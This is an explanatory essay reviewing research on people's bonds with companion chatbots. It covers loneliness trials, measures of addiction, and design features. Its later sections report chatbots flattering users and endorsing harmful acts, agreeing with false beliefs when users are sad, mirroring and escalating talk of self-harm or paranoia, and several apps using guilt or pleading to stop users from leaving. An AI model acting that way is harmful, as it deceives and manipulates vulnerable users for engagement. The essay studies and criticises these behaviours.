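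Some psychologists think there is not yet enough evidence to describe people's relationships with chatbots as attachment or addiction. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of people's involvement with robots and chatbots for the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026. As Dolan recounts, they concluded that people do form personally meaningful connections with these machines, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

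One of the 12 was a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate or high social support from the app. Friendly company can make people feel supported, but to show attachment in the psychological sense, researchers would also need evidence that the students sought the chatbot out when distressed, missed it when it was gone, and felt more able to face the world because of it.

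The review has weaknesses. The team lost the detailed records of its original search and later had to recheck its sources, and it describes its set of 12 studies as non-exhaustive. The studies also covered very different machines, from animal-like care robots to apps built on large language models. A lack of proof in these studies doesn't show that nobody is attached or addicted.

In their trial, Kirk and colleagues met some of the review's criteria by measuring distress at separation and asking people whether they wished they could bring their problems to the chatbot between sessions. They didn't test whether the chatbot served as a secure base or whether people were addicted to it. Showing addiction would require evidence that people had lost control of their use or carried on despite real harm.

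Researchers who use the word "addiction" can point to people who describe it. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on researchers who compared 334 Reddit posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. Some people couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot or became anxious when they tried to quit, and some had trouble at work or in their relationships. One described chest pain when not chatting. The posts are good evidence that such cases exist, but they can't show how common the problem is, because people untroubled by their chatbots have little reason to post.

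The researchers also found three patterns of compulsive use. Some people were absorbed in role-play and fantasy worlds, some treated the chatbot as a close friend or partner, and some were caught in endless loops of questions and answers. Only the second pattern clearly involves an emotional bond. Someone who asks a chatbot about symptoms until three in the morning may have a serious problem with it without feeling any affection for it.

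Researchers often mix up attachment and addiction when they design studies. According to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review of studies of problematic AI use, five of the eight studies that examined psychological and emotional dependence used frameworks designed for addiction. If a researcher asks about a friendship with questions written for gambling, a high score could mean that the friendship is compulsive or only that it matters a great deal. Questionnaires designed for human attachment have the opposite limitation. Neuroscience News, reporting on one adapted for AI, cautions that the results don't mean people are forming genuine emotional attachments to AI.

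Grief is hard to interpret for the same reason. When Replika's makers removed its erotic role-play feature, many users reacted with anger, distress and a sense of loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens these reactions to withdrawal, though it notes that they may not be clinically diagnosable. But people also grieve for things they were never addicted to. Hanna was distraught when her husband died, and nobody would say this showed her marriage was unhealthy.

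The 2026 editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes looking at how people cope after losing a chatbot. According to the editorial, a bond with a chatbot can support someone's life, but it becomes a concern when the person repeatedly can't adapt after that particular relationship changes or ends. On this view, a week of sadness after a companion app shuts down would be understandable. It would be worrying if the person still couldn't sleep or see friends three months later, even with an equally capable chatbot available.

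*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how readily people's impressions of one chatbot carry over to another. In the study, 110 users of AI companions talked to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. However, seeing two chatbots similarly is very different from accepting one in place of the other. The editorial presents the idea as a hypothesis, and testing it would require following people for months after a companion they relied on had changed or shut down.

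## Do chatbot companions take the place of human contact?

In the harmful version of Hanna's story, a researcher who surveyed her in November would find that she used the chatbot heavily and was very lonely, but couldn't tell which came first. Hanna was already lonely in the spring, before she wrote to the chatbot about soup.

According to the compensation hypothesis, lonely people turn to chatbots to make up for contact they lack. According to the displacement hypothesis, chatbots crowd contact out, because time or attention that would have gone to other people goes to the machine. The two hypotheses make different predictions about what happens next:

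| What happens | Compensation predicts | Displacement predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Someone becomes lonelier | She uses chatbots more | Nothing in particular |
| Someone starts using a chatbot more | She feels less lonely and sees people as much as before | She sees people less and may feel lonelier |
| Someone loses access to chatbots | She feels lonelier | She sees people more |

Both could be true of the same person. Hanna might open the app because she is lonely and then let it replace visits to her sister. The compensation hypothesis also combines two claims, that lonely people seek out chatbots and that doing so helps them, and the first could be true without the second.

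Both hypotheses predict a link between chatbot use and loneliness, so surveys that question people only once can't distinguish between them. In *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered*, Bükow (2025) reports that, among nearly 3,300 adults surveyed in Germany, those who regularly chatted with AI about everyday life were often lonelier and more socially isolated than those who didn't, especially if they were men or young. In France, the research centre CRÉDOC (2026) found that 23% of people under 40 had used AI as a friend, a romantic partner or a source of psychological support, and that this use was associated with distress and feelings of loneliness.

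### A month of daily conversations in France

Random assignment can show what chatbot use does to people, because chance rather than loneliness decides who talks to the chatbot. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, ran one of the largest experiments of this kind. They asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The study had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

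The people who had to talk to an AI found the conversations pleasant, but they ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the comparison group. They also ate dinner alone more often, and Osmonbekov reports that they spent less time with friends and family.

The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and in such a big study they could be very small. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the plan for the trial, estimates an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations if 8,000 people complete the trial. If answers to a 0-to-10 question about loneliness have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, that is 0.15 of a point, too small a change to notice in a friend. The result is good evidence that daily AI conversations don't cure loneliness in the general population, but it doesn't show how much worse they made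 people feel over the month.

Drop-out can also distort small effects more easily. If sociable people tired of the daily task and skipped the final questionnaire, while equally sociable people in the comparison group filled it in, the chatbot group would look lonelier even if nobody had changed. The researchers expected to lose about 20% of participants. In a pilot with 1,000 people, the task made no difference to who dropped out. The researchers also planned to adjust for how lonely each person had been at the start, which removes part of the bias.

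The plan also included a stricter check called Lee bounds. If more people finish in one group, the researchers remove its loneliest members until the completion rates match, then start again and remove its least lonely members instead. This gives a worst case and a best case. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing the loneliest 2% of a group lowers its average by about 0.05 standard deviations. At worst, then, a gap of two percentage points in completion could account for an effect near the limit of what the trial could detect, but not for a large one.

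### What the French participants had to do

The instructions matter as much as the drop-out. According to the study's French-language *Questionnaire*, the researchers suggested that people talk about their day, feelings, goals or worries, for as long or as briefly as they liked. Both groups recorded daily whether they had talked to an AI about personal matters. At the end, everyone answered questions about their AI use before questions about their happiness and loneliness. Someone who has just counted 25 days of confiding in a computer program may feel more alone when answering the questions about loneliness. The number of dinners eaten alone is harder to explain this way, because people were recalling the past seven days rather than rating a feeling, though they could have misremembered.

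The comparison group had no equivalent task, such as writing in a diary, so we can't tell whether people became lonelier because they talked to an AI or because they spent a month examining their worries. Fréget and his co-authors had foreseen the second possibility, which they called the rumination mechanism. It would also help to explain why people had fewer dinners with friends. A chat of a few minutes can't have used up the time for a meal, but it might have affected whether people wanted one. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody.

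The trial measured the effect of being asked to talk to an AI, but not everyone who is asked will do it, and some people in the other group were presumably talking to one anyway. Both tend to make the measured difference smaller than the effect of the conversations themselves. For example, if the request changed the behaviour of only half the group, the effect on those people would be twice the average difference.

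People who talk to an AI because a researcher asked them to may respond differently from people who choose to. Someone who opens an app on his worst nights gets company when he needs it, while a participant on day 19 may have had a good day and have nothing to confide. The experiment is therefore a fair test of recommending daily AI conversations to the public, but a weaker test of how they affect people who seek them out.

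### Two weeks without AI

In the American trial that paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, Zhao and colleagues tested whether doing so increased human contact. People who gave them up for two weeks became less lonely than those who gave them up for one day, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt more supported. Two weeks after the ban ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

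Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of these people, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Some said that during the ban they asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. Practical uses of a chatbot can therefore also replace human contact, as when Hanna gets a good answer from one about how to freeze soup and doesn't call her sister to ask.

However, only 8% of those who gave up AI for two weeks mentioned turning to people for things they would have asked an AI, and 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives. The people who used chatbots most each day did not benefit most from stopping, although they should have if each minute with a chatbot replaced a minute of human contact. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may have become part of their routines.

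This trial also had a drop-out problem. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group, probably because the first group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI and the second less than $6. If the busier and more sociable people left the one-day group, those who remained would have been lonelier on average, and giving up AI would look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they gave extra weight to people who resembled the drop-outs, but this corrects only for differences they had measured. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and some may have seen friends more often because they expected giving it up to have that effect.

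Adding AI conversations in a French trial and removing AI in a US trial had opposite effects, as the displacement hypothesis predicts. Neither trial singled out people who depend on a chatbot for company, who might well have become lonelier without it.

### Which comes first over a year?

Experiments rarely last longer than a month, so researchers have also followed people who use chatbots as they please. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in a year. According to PsyPost, 979 of the 2,149 people who completed at least one survey completed all four, and between 26% and 30% of respondents in each survey said they had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

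The researchers measured loneliness in two ways, and the results differed. The first was a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. The second was a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but heavier use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

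Both measures supported the first half of the compensation hypothesis, that lonely people seek out chatbots, but the evidence that chatbots then make people lonelier depended on one question.

Dunn, also senior author on the British Columbia trial, suggests an explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. A person's general sense of connection is close to a stable trait, which a few months of chatting would hardly change, whereas a feeling of isolation comes and goes. That is reasonable, but a single question is also a less precise measure, and imprecision can produce a misleading result. Suppose two women both rate their isolation at 4, but one of them is really closer to 6. She is likely to use a chatbot more and to give a higher rating next time. A statistical model that treats the two as equally isolated at the start may attribute her later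 rating to the chatbot. The broader measure is less prone to this problem, and it showed no clear effect.

The researchers accounted for major life events, which makes some other explanations less likely. After a breakup, for instance, people tended to feel less connected but not to use chatbots more. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. They also measured how people felt, not how often they saw others, and someone can feel more isolated while seeing people just as often.

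### The Character.AI follow-up

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and asked about their human contact. The study began with 1,182 people and ended with 439. Much of the loss was harmless in itself, since 60% of the original participants had left the recruitment website. The researchers corrected statistically for the kinds of people who left, but this can't show what happened to them.

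Of the 439 participants who returned, 108 no longer used Character.AI. Those who had used it most intensively at the start were the most likely to continue, and they later used it more for companionship and disclosed more to it.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether chatbot use was linked to lower well-being through less time with other people. Their calculation has two links, both in standard deviations:

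1. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person.
2. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher.
3. Multiplying the links gives −0.17 × 0.14 = −0.024, which the researchers round to −0.02.

This effect is small. A drop of 0.024 standard deviations would move a participant from the 50th percentile for well-being to the 49th. Even if she used the chatbot more intensely than almost anyone, at three standard deviations above average, the expected drop from lost human contact would be about 0.07 standard deviations, or three percentiles.

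The estimates offer only weak support for the abstract's claim that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and well-being. Intense use had a direct association with well-being of −0.06 after allowing for contact, compared with −0.02 through contact. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that less than a third of the link runs through contact. The direct association wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that doesn't mean it is zero.

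A more basic problem is that the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, when they also measured well-being and current chatbot use, so the answers can't show which changed first. For example, a man might lose his job in March, stop seeing his colleagues, become unhappy and start spending his afternoons on Character.AI. In May he would report heavy chatbot use, little contact and low well-being. He would give the same answers if using the chatbot had led him to see less of his friends, or if he had become depressed, stayed at home and then started chatting. Knowing how he felt a year earlier doesn't help distinguish these cases, because in each one the changes began after that.

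The multiplication can't reveal the mistake because it assumes that chatbot use comes first, contact second and well-being last, and gives the size of the effect if that order is right. With at least three surveys that all asked about contact, the researchers could have checked whether people began seeing their friends less before or after they began using the chatbot more. The researchers acknowledge that two surveys can't fully show how chatbot use and well-being influence each other.

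### What Replika users wrote before and after

People's old social media posts are a record of their lives before they started using a chatbot that doesn't depend on their memory. For *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched Reddit for people who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep", and collected everything they had posted in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. The analysis covered nearly 2,000 users, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

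The researchers compared Replika users with people who posted about assistants such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about neither. They matched Replika users with others whose earlier behaviour on Reddit made them about equally likely to take up the app, then compared how much each group changed. For example, if signs of loneliness rose from 4% to 7% of posts among Replika users and from 4% to 5% among the matched users, the estimated effect would be two percentage points, the difference between the two increases.

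Results were mixed for users who joined a Replika forum. After joining, they wrote more about relationships and expressed more grief than the comparison groups, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

Aalto University describes the study as one of the first causal, long-term examinations of companions' effects at scale. But the method works only if Replika users would have changed as much without the app as the people they were matched with. This is doubtful because, in 18 accompanying interviews, users often said they had turned to a companion during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. For example, a widower who joins a Replika forum a week after his wife's funeral will write more about grief over the next year whatever effect the app has. But he would be matched on his posts from the year before, when his wife was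 alive, with people who are not about to go through a year of grief.

The researchers also used the date of a user's first post in a Replika forum, which may come long after the user first tried the app. Some people may have started posting because something had gone wrong with the app. Replika also removed erotic role-play during the study period, which upset many users.

Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, believes that a companion's undemanding support raises the "perceived cost" of human relationships until people stop reaching out. Friends would seem more tiring by comparison, regardless of how much time people spent with the companion. However, the Reddit posts don't show whether the people who wrote them saw less of others. Some interviewees had the opposite experience, and used the companion to practise difficult conversations before having them in person, for example with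 a supervisor at work.

Talking to an AI can evidently lead to more human contact when people use it for that purpose. Maheshka, Folk and Dunn asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have, then had half of them prepare for it with an AI and the other half talk to the AI about something unrelated. The Association for Psychological Science reports that those who had prepared were more likely to go through with the real conversation.

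### Average users and isolated ones

The evidence suggests that chatbot companions displace a small amount of human contact for an average adult. Both large experiments point in that direction, and heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial also socialised less. Zhao and colleagues provide the only clear estimate of the effect on loneliness, about a tenth of a standard deviation, which smaller trials would usually miss. In the British Columbia trial, where only texting a fellow student clearly reduced loneliness, each group had about 100 students, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. That trial's failure to find harm from the chatbot therefore doesn't contradict the French result.

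Not every result suggests that companions displace human contact. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which students who used a chatbot companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than those who received no intervention. A companion offered through a university may be unusually good at directing students back to it.

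The effect of chatbot companions on isolated people could be smaller or larger than average. A housebound man who has no visitors has little human contact for a chatbot to displace. But a person with one remaining friend loses more from a cancelled visit than a person with ten, and if he finds the chatbot easier company, he may never make a second friend.

The little direct evidence isn't encouraging. For *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt supported by chatbots tended to be less lonely at the next survey, but only if they had started with plenty of support from family and friends. The link wasn't significant among students with little human support, who should have benefited most according to the compensation hypothesis. Feeling supported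 by a chatbot also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people. Hu didn't measure how often the students saw other people. The study also recruited whole classes and couldn't adjust for similarities between classmates, so the results are less certain than the number of students suggests.

Older people may also respond differently. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but gives no comparison with similar people who didn't have one. Fréget and colleagues planned to analyse lonelier and less lonely participants separately. This would be more informative about isolated people than their overall result, although online panel members who often feel left out may still have a spouse and a job.

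Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and there is nothing else. Hanna has an alternative, because her sister keeps inviting her to dinner.

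## What makes a bond with a chatbot unhealthy, and how does design encourage it?

Street points out that a bond with a chatbot lacks community, social norms and shared experience. If Hanna spent every evening on the phone to an old friend instead of a chatbot, other people would know, and her sister could ask the friend why Hanna had stopped coming to dinner. The friend would be busy some nights, would expect Hanna to ask about her troubles too, and might remember Hanna's husband from holidays together.

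Some good relationships lack most of these things too. A bereavement counsellor has never met Hanna's sister and shares no memories with Hanna. But the counsellor works under professional rules, and part of the job is to help Hanna manage without counselling. A chatbot's conduct depends on how a company trains and designs it, and the company may earn more if Hanna keeps using it.

### How training on approval produces flattery

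Suppose Hanna tells a chatbot that she has decided not to visit her sister on Sunday. The chatbot could tell her that she is right to rest, or ask whether she might feel better for going. A rater who sees only this exchange could easily prefer the first reply. People tend to favour information that fits their beliefs and reasoning that leaves them comfortable. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that training a chatbot on people's ratings passes these biases on to it.

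Training can also exaggerate raters' preferences. If they choose the flattering reply 55 times out of 100, the training system scores flattery slightly higher. A chatbot trained to get the highest score may then flatter far more than 55% of the time. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its earlier behaviour, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

A chatbot that understands the user well can flatter them more effectively. Praising Hanna's independence would have little effect if she wants permission to stay at home. When the pleasing reply differs from the useful one, training on approval rewards the pleasing one.

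### Sycophancy in 11 models

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models of the GPT-4o generation endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, all chosen because readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as faking a former supervisor's signature.

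The second figure counts only replies that took a clear side. A typical model took a side on only 1,432 of the harmful statements, so it explicitly endorsed very roughly one in ten of all the harmful statements. The paper's best-known result, that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, appears to be an average gap in percentage points. People's rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design, so a relative increase could not be calculated for those posts.

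Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. On seven-point scales, those whose chatbot endorsed their actions were 1.04 points more convinced that they were in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its replies more highly and were about 13% more inclined to use it again.

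The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A chatbot could therefore identify Hanna's feelings perfectly and still give her bad advice about her sister because it left out her sister's feelings.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much the flattery raised people's confidence and how much the criticism lowered it. In another experiment, they also varied whether the reply sounded friendly and human or neutral and machine-like. The tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

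### What training for warmth does to accuracy

A friendly tone had little effect by itself in that experiment, but training a model to be friendlier can make it agree with users more. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style, telling it to keep the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models factual and medical questions.

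The warmer models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. In the paper's illustration, a sad user says the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. The abstract gives a larger range of 10 to 30 points, but the average is a better guide to the typical effect.

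As a check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates rose by 3 points at most and in some tests fell by as much as 13, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in the smallest one, so a company that relied on such tests could miss the problem.

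The models are now old, and the training was simpler than what large companies use. Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though they didn't test this. The result for sadness matters most for companion chatbots, because people who come to a chatbot for comfort are the most likely to say they are sad.

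### Mirroring a user's mood

Emotional sycophancy is mirroring users' feelings to please them. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) looked for mirroring in more than 30,000 conversations with companions such as Replika and Character.AI, which users had posted as screenshots on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They used software to score the emotions in each message and found that chatbots closely tracked users' moods and consistently affirmed them. When users brought up harmful subjects, such as self-harm and violence, the chatbots' replies showed patterns of compliance and escalation.

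Emotional mirroring alone isn't evidence of harm. Friends also match each other's moods, and a cheerful reply to news of a death would be unwelcome. When someone writes that she hates herself, a good reply can match her sadness while disputing her opinion of herself. It would score as sad, but so would a bad reply that matched her sadness and agreed with her opinion.

The screenshots also can't show how common harmful replies are. People post conversations that are funny, touching or shocking, and half of the excerpts had five turns or fewer. Chu and colleagues cite research showing that users of these forums often treat a chatbot's failures as entertainment, which encourages people to provoke more failures.

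### How a chatbot and a user can reinforce a false belief

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* when two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Dohnány and colleagues argue that a chatbot and a user can get into a similar loop. A man suspects that his colleagues left him out of lunch on purpose, and the chatbot agrees that it sounds deliberate. He takes this as independent support and writes back with more certainty. The chatbot bases its next reply on the conversation, which is now more suspicious.

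The man is wrong to treat the chatbot as a second opinion. Suppose he is 50% sure that his colleagues excluded him, and he asks a friend who would say yes 80% of the time if they had and 20% of the time if they hadn't. If she says yes, he should become 80% sure. If a chatbot would say yes 90% of the time in either case, its answer may sound just as confident as hers, but it gives him no information, so he should still be 50% sure.

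People around him could break the loop, because someone who was at the lunch could tell him what happened, while the chatbot has only what he has written.

To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 short conversations about the missed lunch, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. The more paranoid a message from either side was, the more paranoid the other side's reply tended to be. However, the researchers had told the simulated users to be paranoid to varying degrees and had given the chatbot one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. The simulation shows that the loop can run between two copies of a model, but not that it would draw in a real person.

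Two of the researchers have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at British clinics, though some of these patients might have developed delusions without a chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative and say nobody knows how common the loop is.

### Users who look after the chatbot

Some users come to feel responsible for the chatbot. In a 2024 study of Reddit posts about Replika, Linnea Laestadius and colleagues called this role-taking. Users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions, which they had to attend to. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, describe a woman who told her chatbot partner she felt guilty for not making enough time for it.

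In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas argues that people are motivated to seek comfort when they are distressed and to give it when someone else seems to be. A chatbot that says it is lonely can draw on both motives. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and abandons someone who appears to need her. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to care for may be especially vulnerable. This could include Hanna, who still cooks for two.

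Li thought students in the British Columbia trial were missing the chance to give something back. A needy chatbot appears to offer that chance, but nobody receives the user's care, and Street warns that users may give the chatbot time, money and emotional effort that could have gone elsewhere.

De Freitas predicts that users will respond more strongly to a chatbot's apparent distress as they become more attached to it. Nobody seems to have tested this yet. The closest evidence comes from research on what happens when people try to end a conversation.

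### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Users often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three collections of chats, and more often in longer conversations. They also had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion chatbot and then said goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps and judged whether the replies to the goodbyes were emotionally manipulative.

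The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, averaging 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies. The apps' replies were real, but the farewells were not, although the abstract calls them "real farewells".

In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

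| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in role-play) and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it exists solely for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

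The abstract's claim that manipulation increased engagement "by up to 14×" presumably refers to the number of messages, because the longest average stay was only about six times the shortest. The most effective reply worked by making people curious. Other replies made people angry enough to write back, but usually not for long. Among people who sent at least one more message, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, including one who reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough".

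Pleading kept people the shortest time of the five tactics, and guilt didn't explain why anyone stayed. These results count against De Freitas's caregiving explanation, at least among strangers, though 15 minutes is hardly long enough to feel responsible for a chatbot. Someone who has talked to one every night for months might find it much harder to leave.

An extra minute of chat does little harm by itself, but it matters more to someone who keeps trying and failing to stop at eleven. The tactics can also lose a company customers. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the chatbot's messages were needy or coercive.

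*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes tactics like these as "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after relationships. Other features can prolong use without appealing to emotion. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) points to unlimited topics and the option of running several chats at once.

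Designers did not necessarily plan every clinging reply. Users create many of the characters on these apps, and a model that has learned from fiction may make a jealous lover beg because jealous lovers in stories do. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites a definition of "dark patterns" that covers any interface that steers users in a way that benefits the designer at their expense, whether or not the designer intended it. That seems right for judging the effect on users, though intent still matters for blame. Once a company knows about the pattern, it can choose to remove it, and Flourish's results suggest that a companion can let users leave without pressing them to stay.

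### Grief after an update

Companies sometimes change a companion's personality overnight without giving the user a say, which nobody can do to a human friend. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from the month before and the month after two such changes. One was Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The other was OpenAI's release in August 2025 of GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor.

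The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Among posts expressing this loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These are shares of posts, not of users, and upset people probably post more. The researchers had no clinical assessments of the users.

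Some of the anger could simply be that of customers who lost a feature they had paid for. To separate disappointment from grief, the same team asked Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, users didn't expect to be much more disappointed by losing their companion than by losing a favourite app, brand or car. But they expected to mourn it more than anything else they were asked about except a beloved pet. People may not accurately predict how they would react to a loss. When the companion app Soulmate actually shut down, though, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite.

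The GPT-5 release illustrates a dilemma for developers. Making a chatbot less sycophantic should help users in the long run, but an abrupt change can hurt those who are attached to the version that flattered them.

De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient. But he warns that it can also leave users vulnerable to whatever the company does next.

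### Telling reliance from over-reliance

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a taxonomy intended to separate harmless bonds from worrying ones. They define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for support and help managing one's feelings. It becomes over-reliance when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the user's autonomy. They list 14 behaviours that may indicate over-reliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether one's feelings are justified. They separately list 35 kinds of harm, including distress, lost confidence and damage to other relationships. Because the lists are separate, researchers can study whether the behaviours lead to harm.

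After removing pure role-play, the researchers applied both lists to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one of the 14 behaviours in 63.2% of conversations, but harm in only 12 (10.5%). Five conversations contained about 61% of the messages that showed any of the behaviours.

The 63.2% figure doesn't mean that most of these users relied on a chatbot too much. The most common behaviour it includes was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, as when one user asked it for a story about its life as a spy. The figure also includes sharing details of one's private life. Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behaviour shows that a relationship is harmful.

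The list of harms has problems too. It includes "dependency", which often occurred alongside the behaviour "emotional dependence", but the two are so similar that their overlap is weak evidence that one leads to the other. A chatbot can also upset someone by giving sensible advice. One woman's companion encouraged her to see a therapist, and she replied in despair that she couldn't afford one. It had also helped her consider others' points of view and urged her to seek support from people, and she told it that talking had brought her relief.

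*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of Replika users in which 3% said the app had helped keep them from suicide. They can't know what would have happened without it, but if even some of them are right, discouraging every close bond with a chatbot could lead to deaths.

An automatic warning system would therefore have to pick out the few troubling conversations without interrupting the rest. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether three openly available models could detect the 14 behaviours, but not whether they could detect the harms. For 12 of the behaviours, at least one set-up met their standard, which included a score of 0.70 or more on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

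But one message in five in these tests was a true example, far more than in ordinary use. Emotional dependence, for instance, appeared in only about 1.4% of users' messages. The best detector scored 0.78 for it. If that means it caught 78% of true cases and was right in 78% of its alarms, its performance in ordinary use would work out as follows:

1. In a test with 100 true cases and 400 other messages, it would catch 78 cases and raise 22 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 5.5%.
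2. Among 10,000 ordinary messages, about 140 would be true cases, and it would catch 109 of them.
3. It would also wrongly flag 5.5% of the other 9,860 messages, or about 542.
4. Only 109 of its 651 alarms would be correct, or about one in six.

The real figure could be better because half of the other messages in the tests were deliberately difficult. It would also help to look for repeated signs over several weeks, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, instead of reacting to a single message. But this would require monitoring very private conversations, and a company could use the same signals to keep people engaged.

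Unhealthy attachments can also be hard to recognise early, because they can grow gradually out of harmless exchanges. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon team that is studying court documents and simulated conversations to find the right moment to intervene.

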